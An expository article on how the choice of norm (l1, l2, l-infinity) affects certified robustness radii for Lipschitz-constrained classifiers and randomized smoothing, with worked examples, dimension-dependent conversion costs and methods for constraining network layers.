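# How the choice of norm shapes certified Lipschitz classifiers on images and tabular data

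## Norms, Lipschitz constants and robustness certificates

A Lipschitz classifier is a machine-learning model, usually a neural network, whose class scores can change only at a limited rate as the input changes. If we know this limit and how far one class leads the others, we can compute a minimum distance the input must move before a different class can win. This distance is a robustness certificate for that one prediction. It depends on which of several standard measures, called norms, we use for the size of a change to the input. The choice of norm also affects how researchers design the layers of these networks and which functions the networks can express. It affects how useful the guarantee is to a user as well, because a pixel-by-pixel distance between two photographs means something different from a distance between two rows of a table with columns for age and blood pressure.

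### Adversarial examples

Interest in certificates grew out of a security problem whose discovery *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) credits to two groups working independently. Biggio and colleagues showed in 2013 that an attacker could get past a trained classifier by searching for a small malicious change to its input. Szegedy and colleagues found the same weakness in deep image classifiers, where the altered picture looked just like the original, and named such inputs adversarial examples. To partly explain the weakness, they treated the network as a chain of operations, bounded how much each one could amplify a change, and found that the bounds were very large.

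In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) define an adversarial example as an altered input that changes the predicted class, and seek the size of the smallest such alteration. An attack that finds an adversarial example at distance 0.3 gives only an upper bound on this size, because a better search may find a closer one. A certificate gives a lower bound. Random testing is a poor substitute for either because adversarial changes rarely turn up by chance, even though they take little computation to find.

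### Norms and Lipschitz constants

Let δ be the vector of changes to an input's coordinates. The ℓ1 norm of δ is the sum of the absolute changes, the ℓ2 norm is its Euclidean length, and the ℓ∞ norm, or maximum norm, is the largest absolute change. The general formula is ‖δ‖p = (Σ|δi|^p)^(1/p), with ℓ∞ as the limit as p goes to infinity. For δ = (0.3, −0.4), the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4.

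The choice of norm affects how an attack distributes its changes across features. In *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) observe that minimising the ℓ∞ norm changes every feature slightly, while minimising the ℓ1 norm changes only a few, in the extreme case just one. Minimising the ℓ2 norm spreads the changes out but keeps them somewhat localised.

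A function f is L-Lipschitz if, for every pair of inputs x and y, the size of f(x) − f(y) is at most L times the size of x − y. The Lipschitz constant is the smallest such L, and the output of a 1-Lipschitz function never changes by more than its input does. The constant depends on the norms used to measure the two sizes, so Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) give it two subscripts in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, one for the input norm and one for the output norm. When they omit the subscripts, both norms are ℓ2.

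For a single score, the output norm is the absolute value, so the Lipschitz constant measures how steep the score can be in the chosen input norm. Changing the input of a linear score w·x + b by δ changes the score by w·δ, and the largest such change when δ has norm 1 is the dual norm of w. With ℓ∞ on the input, every coordinate can move by a full unit, so the worst δ follows the sign of each weight and shifts the score by the sum of the absolute weights, which is the ℓ1 norm of w. With ℓ1 on the input, the coordinates share one unit of change, so the worst δ puts it all on the coordinate whose weight is largest in absolute value and shifts the score by the ℓ∞ norm of w. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual. In general, the dual of ℓp is ℓq, where 1/p + 1/q = 1, and Hölder's inequality, |w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖q · ‖δ‖p, extends this bound to changes of any size.

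A network's score is not linear, but near each input its gradient plays the role of w. Weng and colleagues use the standard result that, on a convex region, a smooth score has a Lipschitz constant for ℓp inputs equal to the largest ℓq norm of its gradient there. So a score that is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ∞ must have partial derivatives whose absolute values sum to at most 1 everywhere. With many input coordinates, this is much stricter than keeping the gradient's Euclidean length below 1. A version of the result also holds for networks with ReLU, the common activation that replaces negative values with zero and so introduces points where the function is not smooth.

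### A worked example in three norms

Suppose a classifier has two input features and the score 0.6·x1 + 0.8·x2 + b, and predicts the positive class when the score is above zero. If the score at some input is 0.7, how far can the input move before the class can change?

For a two-class problem with one score, *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) gives the certified radius as |f(x)|/K, where K is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. Here the constant is the dual norm of the weights.

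| Norm on the input | Lipschitz constant of the score | Certified radius | A smallest change that brings the score to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1 | 0.7 / 1 = 0.7 | (−0.42, −0.56) |
| ℓ∞ | 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4 | 0.7 / 1.4 = 0.5 | (−0.5, −0.5) |
| ℓ1 | max(0.6, 0.8) = 0.8 | 0.7 / 0.8 = 0.875 | (0, −0.875) |

The last column shows that none of the radii could be larger. Hein and Andriushchenko prove that this is true of all linear classifiers. For nonlinear classifiers, the certified radius is usually smaller than the true distance to the boundary.

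All three radii describe the same classifier at the same point. The ℓ1 radius of 0.875 is larger than the ℓ∞ radius of 0.5, but it is not a stronger guarantee, because the two norms measure size differently and converting between them introduces factors that depend on the number of features. Each certificate covers changes that another misses. The change (0, −0.8) has ℓ∞ size 0.8, outside the ℓ∞ radius, but the ℓ1 certificate covers it, and the score falls only to 0.06. The change (−0.45, −0.45) has ℓ1 size 0.9, just outside the ℓ1 radius, but the ℓ∞ certificate covers it because its ℓ∞ size is 0.45.

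### From a margin to a certified radius

With several classes, the network outputs a vector of scores F(x) and predicts the class c with the highest score. The margin m is the highest score minus the second highest. For a network F that is L-Lipschitz with the ℓp norm on both its input and output, Luo and colleagues derive the certified radius from Hölder's inequality.

Pick any rival class j. The gap F_c(x) − F_j(x) is the inner product of the score vector with a vector v that has 1 in position c, −1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. When the input moves by δ, the gap changes by v·(F(x+δ) − F(x)), and so

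|change in the gap| ≤ ‖v‖q · ‖F(x+δ) − F(x)‖p ≤ 2^(1/q) · L · ‖δ‖p.

The factor 2^(1/q) is the ℓq norm of v, which has two entries of size 1. The factor L·‖δ‖p is the Lipschitz property. Since the gap to every rival starts at m or more, it stays positive, and class c keeps winning, as long as

‖δ‖p < m / (L · 2^(1/q)).

For ℓ2 the radius is m/(√2·L). For ℓ∞, where q = 1, it is m/(2L). For ℓ1, where q is infinite and 2^(1/q) equals 1, it is m/L.

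If a classifier has Lipschitz constant L, an input change of size ε moves its score vector by at most Lε in the output norm. If that norm is ℓ∞, every score can move by the full Lε, so the top score can fall and a rival score rise by Lε each, closing the gap between them by 2Lε. If it is ℓ1, the scores' movements sum to at most Lε, so the gap can close by at most Lε. If it is ℓ2, the worst case moves each of the two scores by Lε/√2, closing the gap by √2Lε.

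The two-feature example fits the same formula if the positive class gets half the score and the negative class gets minus half the score. The margin is still 0.7, the pair of scores has Lipschitz constant 0.7 in ℓ∞, and the radius is 0.7/(2·0.7) = 0.5, as before.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*, write the radius as 2^(1/p)/2 times the margin, which is the same number, and show that it is the best possible when only the network's Lipschitz property is known. Li, Haque and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks*, prove the bound with elementary calculus instead of Hölder's inequality. They also consider models that compute each class score with a separate 1-Lipschitz network. For these models the best certifiable radius is m/2, even in ℓ2, because two separate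 scores can both change at the maximum rate at once.

More knowledge of the network can give a larger certified radius. Hein and Andriushchenko bound each gap directly, using the largest dual norm of its gradient within a ball around the input. In their experiments, these local constants were up to eight times smaller than global ones. They argue that an ideal robust classifier is nearly flat over large regions and steep only between classes, so a single global constant mostly reflects the steep parts. Designers of Lipschitz networks instead keep the global constant small by constraining each layer, and then train for large margins.

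A large margin does not guarantee robustness by itself. Multiplying every score by ten also multiplies both the margin and the Lipschitz constant L by ten, so the certified radius does not change. Brau and colleagues give an example using one image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. An ordinary network, ResNet-56, has a margin of 10.2 on this image, but a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of about 0.07 is enough to reduce that margin to zero. A 1-Lipschitz network has a certified radius of about 0.24 around the same image.

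L must also be a true upper bound, because an underestimate inflates the radius. CLEVER, the robustness score from Weng and colleagues, estimates the constant from sampled gradients, so it is not a formal certificate, as Luo and colleagues point out. Software flaws can also make certificates wrong. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and colleagues found exploitable flaws in the reference code of a well-known certifier. In one demonstration, a model had certificates at radius 1.58 on 98.42% of a test set of handwritten digits, even though there were many adversarial examples within that distance.

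### Certified accuracy and the limits of a certificate

To compare whole models, researchers fix a radius ε and report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least ε. If a model classifies 80 of 100 test images correctly, 55 of them with a certified radius of at least ε, its certified accuracy is 55%. If an attack limited to changes of size ε flips 15 of the 80, the true robust accuracy is between 55% and 65%. The attack failed on the remaining 10 uncertified images, but another attack of the same size might succeed.

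Correctness enters that figure only through the test labels. A new input has no label, so its certificate shows only that the prediction is stable, not that it is correct. Brau and colleagues point out that a model that is confidently wrong stays confidently wrong throughout the certified neighbourhood. Even a useless model that labels every patient healthy, with the same scores each time, has an infinite certified radius in every norm.

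A model can be certifiable without being robust. A linear classifier always has an exact certified radius, but that radius may be tiny. Conversely, a network trained on heavily distorted data may be hard to fool even though nobody can prove it.

A certificate also covers only changes within a certified radius, measured in the chosen norm. The prediction may or may not hold beyond that radius. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, includes the norm and radius in the robustness specification and describes the usual norms as imperfect models of human perception. A user who cares about another kind of change, such as a slight camera shift, has to check separately how large that change is in the certificate's norm.

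### Lipschitz networks beside other defences

Adversarial training is the standard defence that offers no proof of robustness. The developer searches for a damaging perturbation of each training example and trains the model to withstand it. The search is approximate, so it may miss the worst perturbation, and the only evidence of robustness is that known attacks fail.

Formal verification usually starts from an already trained network. The tools encode the network and the allowed perturbations as constraints and search for a proof that the prediction cannot change. Deciding this exactly is NP-complete for ReLU networks, meaning no known method stays fast as networks grow, so many tools solve a relaxed problem and sometimes return no verdict. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports on the latest round of a competition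 that compares these tools on scalability and speed.

Randomized smoothing works with almost any base classifier. It adds Gaussian noise to the input many times and takes a majority vote, and the certified ℓ2 radius grows with the winning class's lead. The guarantee holds only with high probability, and Zhang and colleagues mention 100,000 noisy copies of a single image as typical. Smoothing is also a Lipschitz method. Brau and colleagues show that applying the inverse of the normal distribution function to the smoothed class probabilities gives scores that are each 1/σ-Lipschitz in ℓ2, where σ is the noise level. The gap between two scores is 2/σ-Lipschitz, and dividing it by 2/σ gives the usual smoothing radius.

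A Lipschitz network needs one ordinary evaluation to certify an input, and its guarantee is deterministic. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) compares Lipschitz certificates with randomized smoothing on the same network, which assigns a class to every pixel. Smoothing needed more than 1,000 samples to overtake the Lipschitz certificate, at roughly 2,000 times the running time. Faster smoothing methods are narrowing such gaps. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports a speed-up of nearly ten times over the conventional procedure.

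The drawback of a Lipschitz network is its constrained architecture. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that such models have often underfitted even small datasets, though their LipNeXt design scales to between one and two billion parameters. According to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026), smoothing and Lipschitz networks now give the best certified results against ℓ2 perturbations. The record is more mixed for ℓ∞ perturbations, where Zhang and colleagues report that Lipschitz networks trailed relaxation-based verification, even on handwritten digits, until researchers abandoned the standard layer design.

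## What a guarantee in one norm says about another

A certified radius in one norm implies a certified radius in each of the others. Some conversions leave the radius unchanged, and others shrink it by a factor that depends on d, the number of input coordinates.

### The three balls

For any vector x with d coordinates,

‖x‖∞ ≤ ‖x‖2 ≤ √d · ‖x‖∞

‖x‖2 ≤ ‖x‖1 ≤ √d · ‖x‖2

‖x‖∞ ≤ ‖x‖1 ≤ d · ‖x‖∞

When only one coordinate is non-zero, all three norms equal its absolute value, so the left-hand inequalities become equalities. The right-hand ones become equalities when every coordinate has the same absolute value. For example, a change of 0.1 in each of 100 coordinates has an ℓ∞ norm of 0.1, an ℓ2 norm of 1 and an ℓ1 norm of 10.

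The ball of radius r is the set of all changes whose norm is at most r. In two dimensions, the ℓ∞ ball is a square, the ℓ2 ball is a disc that touches the middle of each side of the square, and the ℓ1 ball is a diamond inside the disc. All three boundaries meet on the axes, at distance r from the centre, but they differ in the diagonal directions. This difference grows with the dimension d. The corners of the square are √2·r from the centre, and those of a d-dimensional cube are √d·r away.

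A certificate for a ball also covers any shape inside it, so an ℓ∞ certificate also holds for the ℓ2 and ℓ1 balls of the same radius. An ℓ2 or ℓ1 certificate covers only an ℓ∞ ball whose radius is small enough to fit inside the certified ball.

| Certified radius | Implied ℓ1 radius | Implied ℓ2 radius | Implied ℓ∞ radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| r in ℓ1 | r | r/√d | r/d |
| r in ℓ2 | r | r | r/√d |
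| r in ℓ∞ | r | r | r |

These are the best radii that follow from r alone, and a particular classifier may have larger ones. For a linear score with weights w, the true ℓ2 radius divided by the true ℓ∞ radius is ‖w‖1/‖w‖2. This ratio is 1 if a single weight is non-zero and √d if all the weights are equally large. The two-feature classifier from the previous section, with weights 0.6 and 0.8, has a ratio of 1.4, close to the maximum of √2. Converting its ℓ2 radius of 0.7 to ℓ∞ gives 0.495, slightly less than the true 0.5. Converting from ℓ∞ to ℓ2 is less accurate here, because it leaves the radius at 0.5 when the true ℓ2 radius is 0.7.

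The same factor appears in Lipschitz constants, so a score that is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ2 can have a constant as large as √d in ℓ∞. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* reports that its method for detecting attacks, designed for ℓ2, also worked for ℓ∞, but with a much higher false positive rate. The paper attributes the increase to this gap between the norms.

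### The cost for tables and images

| Input | Coordinates d | Cost of ℓ2 to ℓ∞, or ℓ1 to ℓ2 (√d) | Cost of ℓ1 to ℓ∞ (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table with ten numerical columns | 10 | 3.2 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 image, 32×32 in colour | 3,072 | 55 | 3,072 |
| 224×224 colour image, a usual size for ImageNet | 150,528 | 388 | 150,528 |

Researchers usually scale pixel intensities to run from 0 to 1, so one grey level is 1/255. A common test radius for CIFAR-10 is 36/255 in ℓ2. Dividing by 55.4 gives an ℓ∞ radius of about 0.65 grey levels. Image files normally store whole grey levels, so this ℓ∞ guarantee covers no stored image except the original. The ℓ2 certificate covers many others, including images where one colour value changes by 35 levels or about 42% of the values change by one level each. On a 224×224 image, the same ℓ2 radius guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only 0.09 grey levels.

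A common ℓ∞ test radius is 8/255. On CIFAR-10, that ball contains changes with an ℓ2 length of up to 1.74, about 12 times 36/255. Even changing every value by a random amount between −8 and 8 grey levels gives an ℓ2 length close to 1.0, about seven times 36/255. An ℓ2 certificate at 36/255 therefore does not imply an ℓ∞ certificate at 8/255. The reverse does not hold either, because an ℓ∞ certificate at 8/255 alone guarantees an ℓ2 radius of only 8/255.

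### The dimension barrier for randomized smoothing

Certifying ℓ∞ directly would avoid the large loss from converting a guarantee in another norm. For randomized smoothing, this would mean replacing the Gaussian noise with noise better suited to ℓ∞, but three papers in early 2020 found that no choice of noise helps much. Cohen and colleagues, who proved the tight ℓ2 radius for Gaussian smoothing in 2019, had suspected that other noise distributions would give similar guarantees in other norms, and Laplace and uniform noise did work for ℓ1.

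Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) give the simplest argument in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*. They consider a base classifier that depends only on the sum of the coordinates, and noise drawn independently for each coordinate from the same symmetric distribution with standard deviation σ. For two classes and Gaussian noise, the argument is as follows.

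1. Place the input at the origin. The sum of the noise has standard deviation σ√d, because independent errors partly cancel.
2. Let the classifier answer "class one" when the sum is below a threshold s. If class one wins a share p of the votes, then s = σ√d · Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function.
3. Now add ε to every coordinate. This change has an ℓ∞ norm of only ε, but it moves the sum by dε.
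4. The vote is tied when dε = s, or ε = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)/√d.

This is exactly the Gaussian ℓ2 radius, σ · Φ⁻¹(p), divided by √d. A smoothing certificate must hold for every base classifier with the same vote share, including this one, so the ℓ∞ radius cannot be larger. Drawing each coordinate's noise independently from another distribution helps little, because a sum of many independent terms is nearly Gaussian. When σ is 0.25 and the winning class gets 99% of the votes, Kumar and colleagues' general bound limits the ℓ∞ radius for any such noise to 8.1 grey levels on a CIFAR-10 image and 1.2 on a 224×224 image. Gaussian noise certifies 2.7 and 0.38 respectively.

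Drawing the noise uniformly from a cube, the shape of the ℓ∞ ball, gives worse ℓ∞ guarantees than round noise, because a small shift in every coordinate leaves almost no overlap between the old cube and the new one. If each coordinate's noise lies between −b and b, the certified ℓ∞ radius is below 2b/d, however lopsided the vote. On CIFAR-10 this limit is only 0.17 grey levels even with b = 1, which is enough noise to turn a black pixel white. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, find that cube-shaped noise suits ℓ1 attacks, while for ℓ∞ attacks round noise approaches the best shape as d grows.

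Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, drop the assumption of independent noise and ask how large the noise must be. To protect every base classifier against every change of ℓ∞ size ε, a smoothing method needs noise whose distribution stays nearly the same when shifted by any such change. Otherwise, some base classifier could detect the shift and flip the vote. In one dimension, a distribution that barely changes when shifted by some distance must be spread over at least a comparable distance.

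The need for large noise comes from the corners of the cube. A vector whose entries are all +ε or −ε has ℓ∞ norm ε but ℓ2 length ε√d, and many such vectors are perpendicular to one another. In four dimensions, for example, the sign patterns (+,+,+,+), (+,−,+,−), (+,+,−,−) and (+,−,−,+) are perpendicular. In d dimensions, Blum and colleagues construct at least d/2 perpendicular vectors with nearly these norms. The noise must have a typical size of order ε√d along each of them. By Pythagoras's theorem, its total squared length is then of order ε²d², so the average variance per coordinate is of order ε²d. Blum and colleagues extend the result to 99% of the coordinates by removing the noisiest coordinate and repeating the argument.

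The constants in this theorem are loose. For 224×224 images and ε = 8/255, guaranteeing every input where the winning class leads by more than half of the votes requires, according to the bound, an average noise level of at least about 0.6, on a scale where the range from black to white is 1. Gaussian noise would need a standard deviation of about 18, or about 2.6 on CIFAR-10.

Yang and colleagues prove the most general version, which allows the noise distribution to differ from input to input. They make two assumptions:

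- Robustness: if a base classifier gives a class at least 1/2 + s of the votes at an input, that class keeps at least half the votes everywhere within distance ε.
- Accuracy: for any two inputs at least distance 1 apart, some base classifier produces vote shares that differ by at least a fixed amount.

If s is small enough relative to that fixed amount, ε can be at most a constant in ℓ1 and ℓ2, and at most a constant times 1/√d in ℓ∞. The proof treats smoothing as a map from inputs to noise distributions and shows that the two assumptions force this map to roughly preserve distances. In ℓ∞, such a map must distort distances by a factor of order √d, because the sum of d unit vectors, one along each axis with random signs, has an ℓ∞ norm of 1, while a comparable sum in the space of distributions must grow like √d.

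Gaussian noise already attains the limit up to a constant, so certifying in ℓ2 and dividing the radius by √d is close to the best that smoothing can do for ℓ∞ when it uses only the vote shares. This conversion can still be useful at small radii. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, Blum and colleagues used it to certify more test images than any of the published methods they compared it with.

### Ways around the barrier

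Kumar and colleagues discuss an argument by Cohen and colleagues that higher-resolution images may tolerate more noise because their neighbouring pixels are partly redundant. Averaging each 2×2 block halves the standard deviation of the noise, so an image with four times as many pixels may tolerate twice as much noise. If σ can grow like √d without hurting accuracy, the ℓ∞ radius stays constant as d increases.

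This points to a weakness in Yang and colleagues' accuracy assumption, which they describe as very mild. Two images at ℓ∞ distance 1 may differ only in one pixel, black in one image and white in the other, and an image classifier seldom needs to tell such images apart. Noise of order √d would hide that pixel but could leave larger shapes visible.

The experiments partly support the redundancy argument. When Kumar and colleagues compared CIFAR-10 at 8×8, 16×16 and 32×32 pixels, the base classifier tolerated enough extra noise at higher resolution to offset the factor of √d. Blum and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images to 48×48 and 64×64 and raised the noise in proportion to √d, and the curves of certified ℓ∞ accuracy stayed similar. But enlarging an image adds pixels without adding detail, while real high-resolution datasets usually pose harder tasks. Kumar and colleagues found that, at the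 same noise level, the certified ℓ2 radius was not substantially larger on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, so the ℓ∞ radius fell almost as fast as 1/√d.

Another way around the barrier is to measure more than the vote shares under one kind of noise. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing*, also measure the vote under a second noise distribution. They assume that the base classifier is right on essentially all noisy copies whose noise is shorter than some cutoff. Under this assumption, they prove an ℓ2 radius of at least 0.02σ√d when d is large enough and the noise is more concentrated near the input than a Gaussian. This implies an ℓ∞ radius of at least 0.02σ regardless of dimension, or about 2.5 grey levels when σ is 0.5. *Effects of Exponential Gaussian Distribution on (Double Sampling) Randomized Smoothing* (2024) extends the result to a wider family of noise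 distributions.

The practical gain is smaller because the proof requires perfect agreement among the short-noise copies, which no finite sample can establish. Li and colleagues show that sampling error quickly suppresses the √d growth, though their method still gave larger radii than ordinary smoothing on every dataset they tested. The guaranteed minimum exceeds the ordinary ℓ2 radius for a 99% vote only when d is above about 13,500, well above the dimension of CIFAR-10.

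Blum and colleagues suggested reducing the dimension before smoothing. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) does this by smoothing in a low-dimensional space that leaves out statistically insignificant features an attacker could exploit. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) still describes certified ℓ∞ radii as inherently small.

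None of these theorems limits Lipschitz networks built for ℓ∞. For example, the largest coordinate of a vector is a 1-Lipschitz function in ℓ∞ for every d. If a network's ℓ∞ constant is known, its certified radius follows from the margin without a division by √d.

### Small tables, wide tables and small images

For a table with a few columns, the loss from converting between ℓ2 and ℓ∞ is similar in size to other losses in certification. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) compares robustness to ℓ∞ attacks on network-traffic features with certified accuracy in ℓ2. Robustness to the attacks was higher in every case, by up to 30 percentage points. The two figures have different denominators, but the paper also gives as a reason for the gap the cautious estimate from using only 200 noisy copies per certificate.

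The certified radius depends on sample size. If all 200 copies agree, then with the usual 0.1% failure probability we can conclude only that the true vote share is at least 96.6%, which gives an ℓ2 radius of 1.83σ. If 100,000 copies agree, the radius is 3.81σ. Using too few samples can therefore halve the radius, as does converting from ℓ2 to ℓ∞ on a four-column table. On ten columns, conversion divides the radius by 3.2, and a somewhat better model or a larger sample might make up for that. No comparable improvement will make up for the factors of 55 or 388 that apply to images, so image classifiers need the right norm from the start.

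The size of this loss depends on the number of inputs, not on what they represent. Between ℓ2 and ℓ∞, a guarantee loses a factor of 141 on a table with 20,000 gene-expression columns, which is more than it loses on a CIFAR-10 photograph, but only a factor of 8 on an 8×8 greyscale image.

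## Constraining each layer in a chosen norm

To bound a network's Lipschitz constant in a particular norm, designers usually bound each layer's constant in that norm. If functions f and g are both 1-Lipschitz, f sends two inputs a distance r apart to points at most r apart, and g sends those to points at most r apart, so the composition g(f(x)) is also 1-Lipschitz. By the same argument, Lip(g∘f) ≤ Lip(g) · Lip(f) for any constants, so a network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of its layers' constants, provided that each layer's input is measured in the same norm as the previous layer's output.

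A typical layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, adds a bias and applies an activation function to each coordinate. The bias shifts all inputs equally, so it does not change the distance between them. ReLU never increases the difference between two numbers, so it is 1-Lipschitz in all three norms, and only W needs a constraint.

### Matrix norms

Multiplication by W is 1-Lipschitz exactly when the operator norm of W is at most 1. How to compute the operator norm depends on which norms we choose for the input and output.

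- In ℓ2, W maps the unit ball to an ellipsoid. The half-lengths of its axes are the singular values of W, and the largest one is the operator norm.
- In ℓ∞, a unit change to the input can shift each output coordinate by up to the sum of the absolute weights in its row, so the operator norm is the largest absolute row sum.
- In ℓ1, a unit change in one input coordinate adds one column of W to the output. Spreading that unit over several coordinates only averages columns, so the operator norm is the largest absolute column sum.

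The input and output norms can also differ, so a network can change norm at its first layer. If the output norm is ℓ∞, each row acts as a separate linear score, and the operator norm is the largest dual norm of any row. To get an ℓ2 certificate from ℓ∞ layers, a designer can therefore limit each row of the first matrix to Euclidean length 1 and the absolute row sums of all later matrices to 1. A change of ℓ2 size ε then moves each class score by at most ε, which gives a certified ℓ2 radius of half the margin. *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2019) uses this construction for the approximation theorem in the next section.

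The table applies these rules to the matrix with rows (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6).

| Input norm → output norm | Operator norm | Value for the example |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 → ℓ2 | Largest singular value | 1 |
| ℓ∞ → ℓ∞ | Largest absolute row sum | 1.4 |
| ℓ1 → ℓ1 | Largest absolute column sum | 1.4 |
| ℓ2 → ℓ∞ | Largest Euclidean length of a row | 1 |
| ℓ1 → ℓ∞ | Largest absolute entry | 0.8 |

### Ten rotations

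The example matrix rotates the plane by about 53 degrees. A rotation preserves Euclidean length, so the ℓ2 product bound for ten of these layers is 1, which equals their true Lipschitz constant. In ℓ∞ the product bound is 1.4¹⁰, or about 29. But ten rotations amount to a single rotation, and no rotation of the plane has an ℓ∞ norm above √2. The true ℓ∞ constant is 1.14, so the product bound makes the certified ℓ∞ radius about 25 times too small.

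The bound is loose because no input is the worst case for every layer. The first layer maps (1, 1) to (1.4, −0.2), stretching its ℓ∞ norm by the full factor of 1.4. The second layer could do the same only if both coordinates had size 1.4. It maps this point to (0.68, −1.24), so the ℓ∞ norm falls from 1.4 to 1.24, while the product bound allows 1.96. In this example, bounding the network in ℓ2 and converting at the end gives a much tighter ℓ∞ constant of √2.

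A designer could instead divide each matrix by 1.4 to satisfy the ℓ∞ limit. The network would then have a product bound of 1 but a true ℓ∞ constant of 0.04, so the constraint would remove almost all of the slope that the bound allows.

Networks trained without constraints can have far looser bounds. *Lipschitz verification of neural networks through training* (Kuang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which the looseness ranged from a factor of about 100 to more than 10²⁰. It also gives a small example, y = ReLU(1000x) followed by z = ReLU(−1000y), where the product bound is one million even though z is always zero.

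Kuang and colleagues nevertheless recommend the product bound, because adding it to the training loss as a penalty makes the bound tight. They trained a handwritten-digit classifier to 98% accuracy and showed that its ℓ2 Lipschitz constant lies between 5.5 and 6. Upper bounds for networks of comparable accuracy had ranged from 50 to 500. The penalty also worked in their experiments with other norms.

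### Enforcing the limits

For ℓ∞, a program can divide each row by the sum of its absolute weights if that sum exceeds 1. It can instead use projection, which replaces the row with the closest one that satisfies the limit. Projection moves every weight toward zero by the same amount, stopping at zero. For the row (0.9, 0.5, 0.1), division gives (0.6, 0.33, 0.07) and projection gives (0.7, 0.3, 0). Anil and colleagues use projection for their ℓ∞ networks. For ℓ1, the same procedures apply to columns.

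In ℓ2, the cheapest method is spectral normalization, which divides the matrix by an estimate of its largest singular value. This leaves the other singular values below 1, often far below. Many designers therefore require an orthogonal matrix, whose singular values all equal 1. Brau and colleagues group the methods by where they impose the constraint:

- Regularization adds a penalty to the training loss for departing from orthogonality. It brings the matrix close to orthogonal but does not guarantee a limit.
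- Parameterization trains unconstrained numbers θ and computes an orthogonal matrix from them. One such map is the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ. For a 2×2 matrix, θ − θᵀ contains a single free number, the angle of rotation, which training can adjust freely.
- Manifold optimization starts with an orthogonal matrix and changes the optimizer's steps so that the matrix remains orthogonal. LipNeXt, the billion-parameter design from Hu and colleagues, works this way.

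Björck iteration is a common parameterization. Starting from any matrix A with singular values between 0 and 1, it repeats the update A ← A(I + ½(I − AᵀA)), which changes each singular value s to s(3 − s²)/2. A singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999. A value of 0.01 grows by only about half at each early step and needs 14 steps to get equally close to 1. Anil and colleagues found that two or three steps per pass were enough during training, with 15 or more at the end. Stopping early keeps the layer within the ℓ2 limit because a singular value that starts below 1 never rises above 1. After training, the program can store the final matrix, so predictions require no extra computation.

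Orthogonality increased the score difference when Anil and colleagues trained 1-Lipschitz networks to maximize the gap between the average scores of real and generated images. With ReLU activations, the gap on handwritten digits was 0.95 under spectral normalization and 1.40 under Björck iteration. Current designs still follow this approach. For example, the object detector in *LipSSD* (2026) keeps all singular values close to 1 because small ones would weaken its gradients.

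### Why ℓ2 has more tools

The ℓ∞ limit is easier to compute than the ℓ2 limit but harder to satisfy without losing slope. Orthogonal matrices preserve the ℓ2 length of every vector, and they form a continuous family that gradient descent can move through. A square matrix preserves the ℓ∞ or ℓ1 norm of every vector only if it just reorders the coordinates and flips some of their signs. There are finitely many such matrices, so gradient descent cannot move gradually from one to another. *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (Huster, Chiang and Chadha, 2018) reports that a penalty on the ℓ∞ product bound was hard to optimize in deeper networks, while an ℓ2 penalty worked somewhat better.

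The difference matters most for convolutions, the standard layers for images. A convolution applies one small block of weights, the kernel, at every position in the image. The full matrix of this linear map has 65,536 rows for an output with 64 channels (the values stored at each position) on a 32×32 grid. Its ℓ∞ norm is still easy to find, because every row away from the image border contains the same kernel weights.

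The Fourier transform splits a convolution that wraps around at the border into small matrices, one for each frequency. In this example there are 1,024 matrices, each 64×64. The transform preserves ℓ2 length, so the convolution is orthogonal exactly when every small matrix is. This shortcut fails for ℓ∞ and ℓ1 because the transform does not preserve length in those norms.

*Orthogonalizing Convolutional Layers with the Cayley Transform* (2021) points out that reshaping a kernel into a matrix and making that matrix orthogonal does not make the convolution orthogonal. For example, a one-channel kernel (0.6, 0.8) that slides along a row of numbers has Euclidean length 1, but it multiplies the size of a constant signal by 1.4 and the size of an alternating signal by 0.2. Dividing the kernel by √2 makes the convolution 1-Lipschitz, but the alternating signal then shrinks to 0.14 of its original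 size.

Block convolution orthogonal parameterization (BCOP), the method in *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks*, avoids this loss by combining small orthogonal steps. Each step splits the channel values at every position into two perpendicular parts and shifts only one of them by one pixel, which preserves the total length by Pythagoras's theorem. However, orthogonal convolutions form many disconnected families, and gradient descent cannot move between them. In one dimension, with n channels and kernel size K, there are 2(K − 1)n + 2 families. The paper proves that doubling the number of channels lets a single family represent every convolution BCOP can build.

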